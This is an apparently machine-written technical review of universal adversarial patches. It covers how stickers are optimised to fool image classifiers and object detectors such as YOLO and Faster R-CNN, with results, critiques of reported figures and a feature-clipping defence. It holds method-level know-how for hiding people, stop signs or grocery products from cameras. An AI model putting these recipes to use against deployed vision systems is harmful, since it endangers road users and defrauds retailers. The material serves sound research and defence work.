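# Universal adversarial patches against image classifiers and object detectors

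## What is a universal adversarial patch, and what does it attack?

A universal adversarial patch is a small image, printed as a sticker or pasted into a picture file, that makes a computer-vision model give a wrong answer about almost any scene containing it. An attacker computes the pattern once and can then reuse it in new scenes. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) presented the first one, a sticker that led an image classifier to label a photograph of a banana as a toaster. Other researchers soon applied the idea to object detectors, which locate and label people, cars or road signs in camera footage.

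### From faint changes to visible patches

The patch grew out of the adversarial example, a term that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel change that would produce a different label of their choosing. These changes were nearly invisible, and many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

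The attacker's main tool is the gradient, which shows how steeply the model's error rises or falls as each pixel changes, and in which direction a small change raises it. Anyone with the model's weights can compute it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel one tiny step in the direction that raised the error. A step the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time. They argue that each pixel contributes very little, but the contributions add up over the many pixels in an image.

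An attack of this kind can change each pixel by only a small amount, and it is made for a single image. A universal patch has neither restriction. The attacker replaces one region of the image and leaves the rest unchanged. The pixels in that region can take any value that a real image can hold, and keeping them within that range is called clipping. The attacker also optimises the same pattern over many images, so that it doesn't depend on the surroundings in any one of them. The drawback is that people can see the patch, though Brown and colleagues point out that they may take it for a piece of art.

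Attacks optimised over many images predate the adversarial patch. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) used 10,000 images to compute a single faint pattern covering the whole picture. Adding such patterns to 50,000 images not used in the computation changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on the network. An attacker who can only put up a sticker has little use for these patterns, because they cover every pixel.

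A patch can be universal in several senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Brown and colleagues mean that a patch works across scenes, whatever else is in view. A patch can also be universal across instances of an object. A patch for hiding people has to work on people of different builds in different clothes, whereas stop signs look much alike, so success on stop signs is little evidence that a patch will work on more variable objects. Finally, a patch can be universal across models, including ones the attacker never had access to, which is usually called transfer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their patterns "doubly universal" because a pattern made for the network VGG-19, where it changed 78% of labels, still changed more than 53% on each of five other networks. The term "universal patch" normally means only that the pattern works on many images.

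### What classifiers and detectors output

A classifier takes a whole picture and returns a probability for each class it knows, without giving any locations. The probabilities add up to one, so a higher probability for toaster leaves less for banana, and the classifier cannot report the two objects independently. The attacker has to distort only this one list of probabilities.

An object detector returns a set of boxes, each with a position, a class and a score. It first produces many candidate boxes and then discards most of them, and the details of this process affect what an attacker can do.

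*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, a detector that produces all its candidate boxes in one pass. It divides the image into a square grid, and the cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting that object. Each cell predicts a few boxes, each with a confidence value, which is the probability that the box holds an object multiplied by the box's expected intersection over union (IoU) with the object's true box. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two squares 100 pixels wide overlap, with one shifted sideways by half its width, they share 5,000 of the 15,000 pixels they cover, so their IoU is one third. The confidence value is usually called objectness because it does not depend on what the object is.

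In the second version, YOLOv2 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016, *YOLO9000*), every box has its own objectness and class probabilities. Each box starts from an anchor, a preset shape that the network adjusts. The network shrinks the image by a factor of 32, so an image 608 pixels wide gives a grid of 19 × 19 cells. With 5 boxes per cell, there are 1,805 candidates. Each has 85 numbers: four for position and size, one for objectness, and 80 class probabilities. A later version, analysed in *YOLO* (2022), has three grids at different resolutions and 10,647 candidates. The YOLO family remains among the most widely used for real-time work, according to *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026).

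Most of YOLOv2's candidate boxes contain no object, so it multiplies each box's objectness by its highest class probability and discards the box if the product falls below a threshold. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) used a threshold of 0.1. The invented values below show how an attacker can exploit this rule.

| Situation | Objectness | Highest class probability | Product | Outcome |
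|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | 0.80 | stop sign, 0.90 | 0.72 | reported as a stop sign |
| Patch lowers objectness | 0.10 | stop sign, 0.90 | 0.09 | discarded |
| Patch shifts the class | 0.80 | frisbee, 0.70 | 0.56 | reported as a frisbee |
| Patch on a bare wall | 0.22 | stop sign, 0.55 | 0.12 | reported as a stop sign |

An objectness of 0.2 and a class probability of 0.5 are enough for the wall to reach the threshold. The threshold is a setting that varies. Eykholt and colleagues give a default of 25% for YOLOv2 and 80% for the version of Faster R-CNN, another detector, that they used. A higher threshold makes real objects easier to hide and false ones harder to create.

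The remaining boxes still include duplicates, because several candidates often fit the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes them by taking the highest-scoring box of a class, deleting every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeating this with the next highest-scoring box left. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and three "person" boxes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If the 0.8 box has an IoU of 0.7 with the 0.9 box and the 0.6 box has an IoU of only 0.1 with it, the procedure deletes the 0.8 box and keeps the 0.6 box as a second person.

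To hide an object, an attacker has to suppress every good candidate box around it. If a patch pushes only the 0.9 box below the threshold, the 0.8 box is no longer deleted and the detector still reports the person. Eykholt and colleagues therefore minimised the highest stop-sign probability found in any box of any cell. An attacker creating a false object needs the detector to report only one box.

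Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) detects objects in two stages. A region proposal network first scores nine anchors at each position on whether they contain an object, regardless of class, or about 20,000 anchors for a 1000 × 600 pixel image. Non-maximum suppression with an IoU limit of 0.7 cuts these to about 2,000 proposals, and the best 300 or so go to a second stage that assigns classes and refines the boxes. The detector can therefore miss an object because no good proposal reaches the second stage or because the second stage labels the proposal as background.

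Some detectors are built on transformers, networks that relate all parts of an image to one another. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such detector, DETR, which fills a fixed number of slots, each with either one box and a class or "no object". Training matches every real object to exactly one slot, so DETR needs neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression.

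### Goals, access and the physical world

An attack on a classifier aims to make it misclassify an image. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a class the attacker chose. Attacks on detectors can have three further goals, which match the last three rows of the table. A vanishing attack makes the detector miss a real object, a label-switch attack makes it assign the wrong class to an object it detects, and a creation attack makes it detect an object that is not there. The patch can be on the object it affects (an on-object patch) or elsewhere in view (a remote patch).

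Researchers use different names for the goals of attacks on detectors. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call them vanishing, miscategorization and fabrication in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, and add attacks that slow a detector down by flooding non-maximum suppression with boxes. They count vanishing as targeted, with "background" as the target, whereas Eykholt and colleagues call their own vanishing attack untargeted.

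A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, but can either query the model and study its answers, or optimise the patch on a surrogate (a model that is available) and hope it also works on the target. A black-box attacker who can send thousands of queries is much better placed than one with a printed sticker and one try.

Tests also differ in how the patch reaches the model. In a digital test, the researcher inserts the patch directly into the image file. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps of a physical test, in which the attacker computes the pattern, manufactures it, and captures it with a camera before the model receives the image. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and lighting, distance and viewing angle all change how the pattern appears in the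 image.

Ordinary adversarial examples tend to stop working when the viewpoint or the light changes. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues devised in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). At each step of the optimisation, the computer applies a batch of random changes to the current pattern, such as rotations, rescalings, shifts and differences in brightness. It then adjusts the pattern to improve the average result, which favours patterns that work in most conditions over those that work in only one. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle made this way and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle, the chosen target, in 82 photographs and a turtle in only 2.

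For a universal patch, unlike the single turtle, the random draw also includes the background image and the patch's position in it. Position is a particular problem with detectors, because moving an object puts it in different grid cells. Eykholt and colleagues' first perturbations failed when the stop sign moved from its original position in the image, so they began placing and rotating the sign at random during optimisation. The method prepares a pattern only for the variation the attacker included, and Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally required a stronger perturbation.

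### How researchers measure success

A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the real object's box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported boxes that are correct. Average precision is the precision for one class averaged over different levels of recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this value over all classes, and a successful attack lowers it.

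Drops in mAP are hard to compare because some researchers also average mAP over several IoU levels. On COCO, a standard detection dataset, Redmon and Farhadi report an mAP of 44.0 for YOLOv2 at an IoU of 0.5, and 21.6 averaged over levels from 0.5 to 0.95. A 20-point drop would be less than half of the first figure and nearly all of the second.

mAP also doesn't show which goal an attack achieved. Missed objects lower recall, invented objects lower precision, and a switched label lowers both, since it adds a false box and loses a real object. Recall and mAP can even move in opposite directions. When Redmon and Farhadi added anchors to YOLO, recall rose from 81% to 88% while mAP fell from 69.5 to 69.2. For a vanishing attack, recall is a more direct measure than mAP.

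Attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attack achieves its goal, and each study defines its own cases and goal. The rate for Athalye's turtle is 82% if only the label "rifle" counts as success and 98% if any wrong label counts. Eykholt and colleagues count the video frames in which YOLOv2 fails to detect a stop sign covered by an adversarial poster, which were 202 of 236 indoors and 156 of 215 outdoors. This count includes any frames in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign too, so it is most informative when compared with the same count for an unaltered sign. Brown and colleagues ran a similar control for their classifier patch by putting an ordinary picture of a toaster through the same test.

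## How can one patch control a classifier on almost any image?

A sticker that works in any scene has to influence the classifier more than the rest of the scene does. Brown and colleagues found one by optimising its pixels to maximise the average probability of a chosen class, such as toaster, over many photographs and many ways of placing the sticker.

### The optimisation

The method builds on expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues devised for a single image or object. Call the original x, the altered version x′ and the target class y, and let t be a random transformation, such as a rotation. The attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

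E[ log P(y | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

where E stands for the average over random draws of t. The first term rewards a high probability for the target class after the transformation. The second is a penalty for visible change. It uses a measure d of how different the altered and original versions look after the same transformation, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts.

Brown and colleagues dropped the penalty, since a patch is allowed to be visible, and widened the average. They define a patch application operator, A(p, x, l, t), which applies the transformation t (a rotation and a change of size) to the patch p and then pastes the result over the image x at location l. A mask allows the patch to have any outline. The trained patch is

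p̂ = arg maxₚ E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

which means the patch p that makes the average log probability of the target class ŷ as large as possible. The average now runs over training images and locations as well as transformations.

There are far too many combinations to try them all, so training estimates the average from small random samples:

1. Draw a batch of training images and, for each, a random location, rotation and size.
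2. Use the operator to paste a transformed copy of the current patch into each image.
3. Run the classifier on the results and average the log probability of the target class.
4. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to the patch's pixels, leaving the photographs and the classifier's weights fixed.
5. Move the patch's pixels a small step in the direction that raises the average, and clip them to the valid range.
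6. Repeat with a new batch.

Step 4 is possible because each pixel in a rotated or resized picture is a weighted sum of the original pixels. The computer can therefore calculate how each patch pixel affects the classifier's answer through the pasted copy.

The logarithm also matters because raising the target's probability from 1% to 2% adds as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore gains much more from images on which the patch still fails badly than from those on which it already works.

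### The toaster experiments

Brown and colleagues attacked five networks (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19) trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They optimised one kind of patch on a single network and tested it on that network, and optimised another on all five together and averaged its success across them. For a black-box test, they optimised a patch on four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. The control was an ordinary picture of a toaster.

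The experiment tested each patch size separately on 400 random images, with the patch at a random location. With 400 images, a success rate near 90% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The toaster picture fooled the classifier much less often than the optimised patches did, so simply adding a toaster to the scene does not explain the effect.

The patch's success depended heavily on its size. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) puts the white-box success rate at about 90% for a patch covering about 10% of the image, which for a square patch means almost a third of the image's width. Brown and colleagues' conclusion that the patch fools classifiers "regardless of the scale" is therefore too strong. They themselves note that a universal, targeted patch has to be much larger than an attack on one known image. Earlier work had fooled a classifier on most 32 × 32-pixel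 images by changing a single pixel, but that change was tailored to each image, and any wrong answer counted as a success.

A patch can also be disguised. During training, the researchers penalised the squared pixel differences between the patch and a tie-dye pattern, and cut the patch to the shape of a peace sign. The disguised patches kept much of their effectiveness, but Karmon and colleagues estimated that they had to cover about 35% of the image to reach a similar success rate.

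In the best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues printed a patch on a standard colour printer and laid it on a table beside a banana and a notebook. Adding the patch changed VGG16's classification from banana, with 97% confidence, to toaster, with 99% confidence. The test was physical but also white-box, because VGG16 was one of the five networks used to make the patch.

The same patch did poorly on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app whose model the researchers had not used. It had some effect only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. The researchers suggest this may be partly because they had not restricted the patch to colours that a printer reproduces well. The test combined an unknown model, printing and a camera, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the poor result. The researchers advise readers who print the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees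 of upright.

### A patch covering 2% of the image

Karmon and colleagues were studying the blind spots of classifiers and didn't plan to print their patch, so they could leave out rotation and resizing and use a much smaller patch. They tested it on Inception v3. The patch measured 42 × 42 pixels on a 299 × 299 image, about 2% of the area, and they placed it near a corner so that it would rarely cover the main object.

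They also changed the objective. A classifier computes a raw score for each class before it converts the scores into probabilities. If M(y | x′) is the raw score of class y for the patched image x′, LaVAN maximises

M(target | x′) − M(source | x′)

where the source is the class the network originally reported. Each step thus pushes the answer towards the target and away from the class it has to beat. Working with raw scores keeps the classes separate, which Karmon and colleagues say makes the optimisation converge faster.

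They first made each patch for one image and one location, and let its pixel values go beyond the range an image file can hold. The network predicted the target class in 91% of cases. But shifting a patch by a single pixel brought back the original label with high confidence, and moving it to another image also failed unless they also copied a border of the original picture around it.

At each training step, the universal patch was placed at a random location on an image drawn at random from a set of 100. Training stopped once the target class's probability had reached 90% in 30 consecutive steps. Patches were made this way for 14 target classes, and each was tested in the bottom right corner of 100 new images.

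| Result on new images | Unrestricted pixel values | Valid pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Target class has at least 90% probability | 43% | 28.3% |
| Target class is the top answer | 89% | 74.1% |
| Original class is no longer the top answer | 100% | 78.9% |

Only the patches in the right-hand column could exist as pictures. When one of these patches changed the original label, the new label was nearly always the patch's target. The corner may also be a hard position for a patch to work from. When the researchers moved the unrestricted patches across whole images, the target reached 90% probability in 83% of positions, compared with 43% of images in the corner test.

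These patches are about a fifth of the size that Brown and colleagues needed, but the conditions were easier. The patches always appeared upright and at the same size, and they were tested only on the network used to make them.

### Some targets are much easier than others

The average is 74.1%, but the results vary widely between classes. The table gives the average probability of the target class for a few of the pairs that Karmon and colleagues tested, all with valid pixel values.

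| Object in the image | Target: baseball | Target: tree frog | Target: iPod | Target: volcano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Minivan | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Football helmet | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Hatchet | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The baseball patch works on almost any image, while the volcano patch rarely works. Karmon and colleagues suggest this is because a baseball is recognisable from local detail such as its stitching, which fits into a small square, while recognising a volcano depends on the layout of a whole scene. They offer this as a guess because they had only 14 targets. A patch's success also depends on the object already in the picture. Every patch did poorly on images of academic gowns, where even the baseball patch averaged only 0.18.

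The gap narrows with a larger patch and a simpler task. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) made universal patches for each of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC, a smaller photo collection. The patches covered 8.2% of the image and produced the target class in 92.6% to 100% of cases. An attacker who can choose the target therefore has a considerable advantage over one who needs a particular wrong answer, especially with a small patch.

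### Is the patch more salient than real objects?

Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to the way classifiers are trained. A photograph may show several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network has to learn which item is the most salient. They believe that the patch is far more salient than any real object and so takes over the answer. (On the same reasoning, they expected an object detector simply to report one more toaster.)

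Karmon and colleagues tested this idea by reversing attacks. They took a patched image, such as a killer whale classified as a baseball, and used gradient steps to adjust the whole image until the network classified it as a killer whale again. Then they mapped where the pixels had changed most. They expected most of the change to fall inside the patch if the network was responding mainly to it.

Repairing a patched image to restore its original class usually changed other parts of the image more than the patch. When a sports car was classified as an iPod, the repair strengthened the front of the car and left the patch almost untouched. The researchers repeated the test on 2,800 patched images and looked for the 42 × 42 square that changed most. For patches with valid pixel values, this square overlapped the patch in only about 5% of cases when they added up all the changes in each square,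 and in under 1% when they used the largest single change. Changes meant only to move the classification away from baseball gave almost the same figures. The researchers concluded that the patch is not very salient to the network.

But a gradient measures only the effect of a small further change, which can differ greatly from how much a region already contributes. Many classifiers, including Inception v3, make this difference easy to see. Their last convolutional layer divides the image into a coarse grid and describes each cell with a list of numbers, called a feature vector. The network averages these vectors over the grid, a step known as global average pooling, and computes the score of each class from the average:

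score of class y = (1/n) · Σ (fᵢ · w_y) + b_y

Here n is the number of cells, fᵢ is the feature vector of cell i, and w_y and b_y are fixed weights for class y. A given small change to fᵢ has the same effect on the score in every cell, so at this layer the gradient is identical for a cell that determines the predicted class and for a cell of empty sky. Earlier layers can make the gradients of individual pixels differ, but a large contribution to the score does not necessarily mean a large gradient.

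Subramanya and colleagues reached a similar point by examining Grad-CAM, a popular method that draws a heatmap of the regions behind a network's answer. The attacker changes only the pixels in the patch, so the patch must have caused the new answer, and a method that highlights something else has failed to find the cause. For patches made for single images and covering 8.2% of the picture, Grad-CAM placed 76% of its heat on the patch, which seems to support the salience explanation.

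The results for their universal patches were less clear. The share of Grad-CAM heat on the patch was 98.2% when the target was a television, 16.9% for a horse, 1.1% for a potted plant and zero for a bus. Yet the bus patch worked on 92.6% of images and the potted plant patch on 98.7%. These patches had not been designed to evade Grad-CAM. When the researchers added a penalty for heat on the patch, the share fell below 4% for all 20 classes, and most patches still worked on more than 90% of images. So neither kind of map is enough to determine whether the patch dominates the network's answer.

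A better test examines the feature vectors and then intervenes on them. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a pixel mainly affects the feature vectors near it, and its influence fades with distance roughly like a bell curve. A small patch therefore leaves most of the grid almost unchanged. Those cells still support the true class, so the patch can dominate the average only by creating very long vectors in the few cells it reaches.

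In an invented example, a patch affects four cells of a 49-cell grid. The vectors in the other 45 cells have length 1, and each adds 0.2 to the banana total, which makes 9. The four patch vectors have length 4, and each adds 3 to the toaster total, which makes 12. The classifier therefore chooses toaster, even though the patch affects less than a tenth of the grid.

Yu and colleagues used the scoring formula to estimate how large the patch's effect has to be. For ResNet-50 and a patch covering 5% of the image, the largest change to any feature vector should be at least 2.2 times the average length of the vectors in the clean image. This held for 99.2% of the images they tested. The ratio grew with depth, from 1.05 in an early part of the network to 3.39 at the end, so the effect builds up from layer to layer.

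At several points in the network, they then shortened any vector longer than 1.1 times the average length to that limit, keeping its direction. In the invented example, the limit is about 1.37, which reduces the toaster total from 12 to about 4, so the classifier outputs "banana".

Brown and colleagues' patch reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 0.3%. With the limit in place, accuracy under attack was 59.6%, and accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, to 73.3%. The limit raised Inception v3's accuracy under attack from 0.4% to 59.6%. Yu and colleagues optimised new patches against the modified networks, so even an attacker who planned around the limit did far worse than before.

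This is good evidence that universal patches defeat these networks mainly by producing unusually strong features. *PatchGuard* (2020) uses the same idea to defend networks in which each feature depends on only a small part of the image. An attacker then has to create a small region of abnormally high values, which the defence finds and masks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in traffic-sign classifiers, where a background patch 48 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image was large enough to act as the "primary" sign.

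Brown and colleagues were thus broadly right, provided that "salient" means contributing strongly to the features that determine the classifier's answer. But Yu and colleagues' account is incomplete. The modified ResNet-50 still lost about 14 points of accuracy to the patch. The derivation also assumes global average pooling, which VGG16, the network in the banana demonstration, does not use.

It is also unclear what the strong features represent. Many of Karmon and colleagues' patches look like small versions of their targets, with fur, eyes or beaks, so they seem to exaggerate cues that the network already associates with the class. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) describes a way to test this by pasting photographs of real objects with the suspected feature into other images and seeing whether the classifier makes the same mistake. Without that test,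 a patch may appear to work because of its recognisable parts when a less obvious pattern is responsible.

### Stickers on groceries

In *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) made a universal patch with less data by using what networks have already learned. They designed the untargeted attack for automatic checkouts, where a camera identifies the goods and a shopper could easily add a sticker to a package.

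Classifiers rely heavily on texture, so the researchers first made a starting pattern by blending textures from 200 product images that were hard for the network to classify, then keeping only the part that most influenced its output. They then optimised this pattern on "prototypes", synthetic images generated to give one class the highest possible score. The optimisation lowers the probability of the correct class relative to the most probable incorrect class, under random rotations and distortions.

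The patch cut the accuracy of a ResNet-152 trained to recognise 200 grocery products to 5.42%, although it covered only about 0.4% of the image (32 × 32 pixels in 512 × 512). Patches from three earlier methods, including that of Brown and colleagues, left accuracy between 19.78% and 38.89%. Much of the gain came from the starting pattern, since accuracy was 17.67% when the same procedure began with a plain white square.

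The prototypes mainly reduced the amount of training data needed. A patch trained on 1,000 prototypes reduced accuracy to 6.51%, about the same as one trained on 2,000 real photographs (6.57%). Training on 10,000 photographs reduced accuracy slightly further, to 5.40%. The patch also worked on products that were absent from its training data. When Liu and colleagues trained it on only half of the 200 classes, accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 7.23%.

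Accuracy was higher on networks that the patch was not made for. It was 22.24% on the closely related ResNet-101 and 73.72% on VGG-16, where the older patch by Brown and colleagues gave almost the same result (73.82%). Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy on unpatched images alongside these figures, so the size of each drop is unclear.

They ran a physical black-box test on the image recognition of two Chinese shopping platforms, Taobao and JD, as stand-ins for a checkout. They photographed four products from five angles and four distances, with and without a printed patch. Accuracy fell from 100% to 56.25% on Taobao and from 95% to 55% on JD. This result is stronger than that of the Demitasse test, though the attack only had to cause any error. The comparison was with bare products, so part of the drop may come from having any sticker on the package.

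### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Universal patches still work in recent tests, but their success rates vary widely between networks. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) applied ten patches to 5,000 ImageNet images. Pintor and colleagues had optimised these patches on three older networks and published them in 2023. The patches produced their target class in 58% of cases on SqueezeNet, 46% on ResNet-18 and 26% on AlexNet, the three networks used to optimise them. On other networks, the rate was 7% for ResNet-50 and under 1% for two transformers.

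Targeted success rates understate the damage. On ResNet-50, the patches had a targeted success rate of only 7%, but they reduced accuracy from 82.7% to 60.9%. Kumar and Agarwal also found that adding random noise to the whole image made the patches more effective. With one common type of noise, targeted success rose from 46% to 78% on ResNet-18 and from 7% to 28% on ResNet-50. Noise may weaken the real object's features more than the patch's, though the experiment did not test this.

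Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, report much higher rates on newer models. They adapted four transformers, including one based on Meta's DINOv3, to decide whether an image shows a person, and optimised a patch against each. With the patches added, the classifiers missed between 40% and 99.97% of people, and the DINOv3 one missed 65%. But the classifiers had only two classes to choose between, and the patches covered 30% to 60% of each image, which was already cropped closely around the person. A plain grey square of that size might also hide many people, and the study did not include one as a control.

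Universal patches also affect models that link images to text. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one for infrared cameras and tests it on CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it to written labels. In the published examples, CLIP recognised people with at least 96% probability before the attack, but labelled them as zebras, giraffes, an elephant or a frisbee afterwards. The patch also affected LLaVA-1.6, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images, lowering the score for its image descriptions from 68.0 to 52.8. Three competing infrared patterns lowered that score by 4 to 7 points.

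## How can a patch make a detector miss objects it does not touch?

Brown and colleagues expected a toaster patch to add a toaster to a detector's output and leave the rest unchanged. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found early support for this in *DPATCH*. When they pasted the toaster patch into a photograph, Faster R-CNN still recognised every object in it.

Later tests give similar results. *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (2023) compared DETR, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and found that adversarial stickers that overlapped no object left the other detections intact. Kumar and Agarwal found that patches optimised for classifiers lowered the mAP of YOLOv8 through YOLOv11 by only three to four points.

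But Liu and colleagues also made a patch that, when placed in the top left corner of a picture, could make both Faster R-CNN and YOLO miss almost every object. The difference is what they optimised it to do.

### DPatch

Liu and colleagues attribute the toaster patch's failure to the number of targets. Faster R-CNN considers about 20,000 regions per image, and a patch that hides objects has to affect both the boxes and the classes of regions all over the picture.

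Detectors learn from images whose labels list the true boxes and classes, and a loss function measures how far the output is from the label. DPatch leaves the network alone and falsifies the label. The new label lists a single object, which is the patch itself, with a box around it and a class of the attacker's choice. The computer then adjusts the patch's pixels to make this false label as accurate as possible:

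P̂ = arg minₚ E[ L(A(x, s, P); y, B) ]

Here A pastes the patch P into the image x at position s, y is the chosen class, B is the box around the patch, and L is the detector's own training loss. The loss falls when the network detects the patch. Because every real object now counts as background, the loss falls further when the network stops detecting anything else.

The paper describes the untargeted version in two ways. Its formula maximises the loss on the true boxes and classes, but its description of training again uses the patch's box as the label, with class number 0. The difference matters because the formula is close to a method that later proved much stronger.

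Liu and colleagues tested DPatch on PASCAL VOC. The default patch was 40 × 40 pixels, and some targeted patches were only 20 × 20, well under 1% of a typical image. The table gives the mAP with each patch.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.10 | 65.70 |
| Untargeted | 2.90 | 0.00 as printed, 3.4 from the class figures |
| Targeted | 0.98 as printed, 1.4 from the class figures | 1.85 |
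| Made on the other detector | 1.72 | 0.02 |
| Untargeted, made with COCO images | 28.00 | 24.34 |

The famous mean average precision of zero for YOLO is a mistake, because the paper's own figures for each class average 3.4. Seven of the 20 classes score 9.1, which is one eleventh of 100. VOC's 2007 rules average the precision at 11 levels of recall, so in these classes the detector probably got its most confident box right and found almost nothing more. The attack still worked very well, but the zero is still repeated, including in a table in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026).

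The targeted patches indicate that false boxes alone did not cause the low mAP. One patch targeted the "tv" class, and false "tv" boxes can reduce precision only in that class. Average precision also fell to zero or nearly zero in most of the other classes, so the detector must have missed the real objects, or at least given them wrong boxes or labels. In the published examples, Faster R-CNN reported only a single television in the corner, with a probability of at least 0.997.

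Liu and colleagues also mapped where the detectors' candidate regions fell. YOLO's were spread over the whole image until the patch was added, and then clustered in the two grid cells that the patch occupied. Faster R-CNN's candidate regions shifted towards the patch too.

### Size, position and target class

Three more experiments on Faster R-CNN varied one property of a targeted patch at a time.

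| Property | Setting | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Size (target: cow) | 20 × 20 pixels | 0.38 |
| | 40 × 40 pixels | 0.36 |
| | 80 × 80 pixels | 0.29 |
| Position (target: bike) | fixed corner | 25.4 (printed as 25.14) |
| | random | 25.5 |
| Target class | cow | 0.38 |
| | tv | 0.98 |
| | bike | 24.72 |
| | boat | 33.50 |

The target class mattered most. When the target was a bike, the network soon learned to classify the patch as a bike, but after 200,000 training steps it still could not place the box accurately. This problem did not occur with the "tv" patch. Liu and colleagues don't explain why some classes are easier, and they tested only four classes.

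The size experiment shows little about the effect of patch size, because the smallest "cow" patch had already removed nearly all of the detector's accuracy. A patch with 16 times the area could lower it only slightly further. Repeating the test with the much weaker "bike" patch would have been more informative.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the position experiment that the attack is "location-independent", since a detector processes the whole image before it selects any region. But the experiment compares only averages. A patch at random positions could work very well near objects and poorly far from them, and still have the same average as a patch in the corner.

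The DPatch made on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's mAP to 0.02, further than the patches made on YOLO itself did. This is odd because a patch normally loses some of its effect on a network it was not made for, as Liu, Wang and colleagues' grocery stickers did. A likely reason is that DPatch's pixels did not have to be real colours.

### Clipping and a better loss

Lee and Kolter (2019) pointed out in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* that Liu and colleagues never clipped DPatch's pixel values to the valid range, so the patches could not be printed or saved as ordinary images. Values far outside that range would probably produce extreme features in almost any network, which could explain why DPatch transferred so well.

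Lee and Kolter also dropped the false label. They kept the true boxes and classes, y, and looked for the patch δ that makes the detector's loss on them as large as possible:

arg max_δ E[ J(h(A(δ, x, t)), y) ]

J is the loss, h is the detector, and A applies a random transformation t to the patch and pastes it into the image x. Each training step adjusts the pixels by

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇J) )

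Only the sign of the gradient ∇J counts, so every pixel moves by the same small amount α before clipping.

They compared the two methods on YOLOv3 and COCO. Since mAP depends heavily on the detector's confidence threshold, they tested three values.

| Patch | mAP at 0.001 | mAP at 0.1 | mAP at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 50.3 | 40.9 |
| DPatch, unclipped, fixed corner | 9.21 | 7.23 | 4.88 |
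| Lee and Kolter, unclipped, fixed corner | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| DPatch, clipped, random placement | 39.6 | 34.7 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter, clipped, random placement | 13.8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |

With valid colours, DPatch was only slightly more harmful than a random image. Lee and Kolter's patch still cut the detector's accuracy (mAP) by about three quarters at the lowest threshold, from 55.4 to 13.8. At a higher threshold, accuracy fell from 40.9 to 7.2. Their summary of a drop "from 55.4 to single digit mAP" slightly overstates the effect because it combines the starting figure from one threshold with the result from another.

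The two settings in the table differ in more than clipping, so the table does not show how much clipping alone weakens the attack. The unclipped patches were always 120 × 120 pixels, about 8% of the image, and always in the top left corner. The clipped ones appeared anywhere, at widths from 80 to 120 pixels, with small rotations and large changes in brightness. Any of these differences would weaken a patch. Karmon and colleagues' classifier test isolates the effect of clipping better, since nothing else changed. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, because both were tested under the same conditions in each setting.

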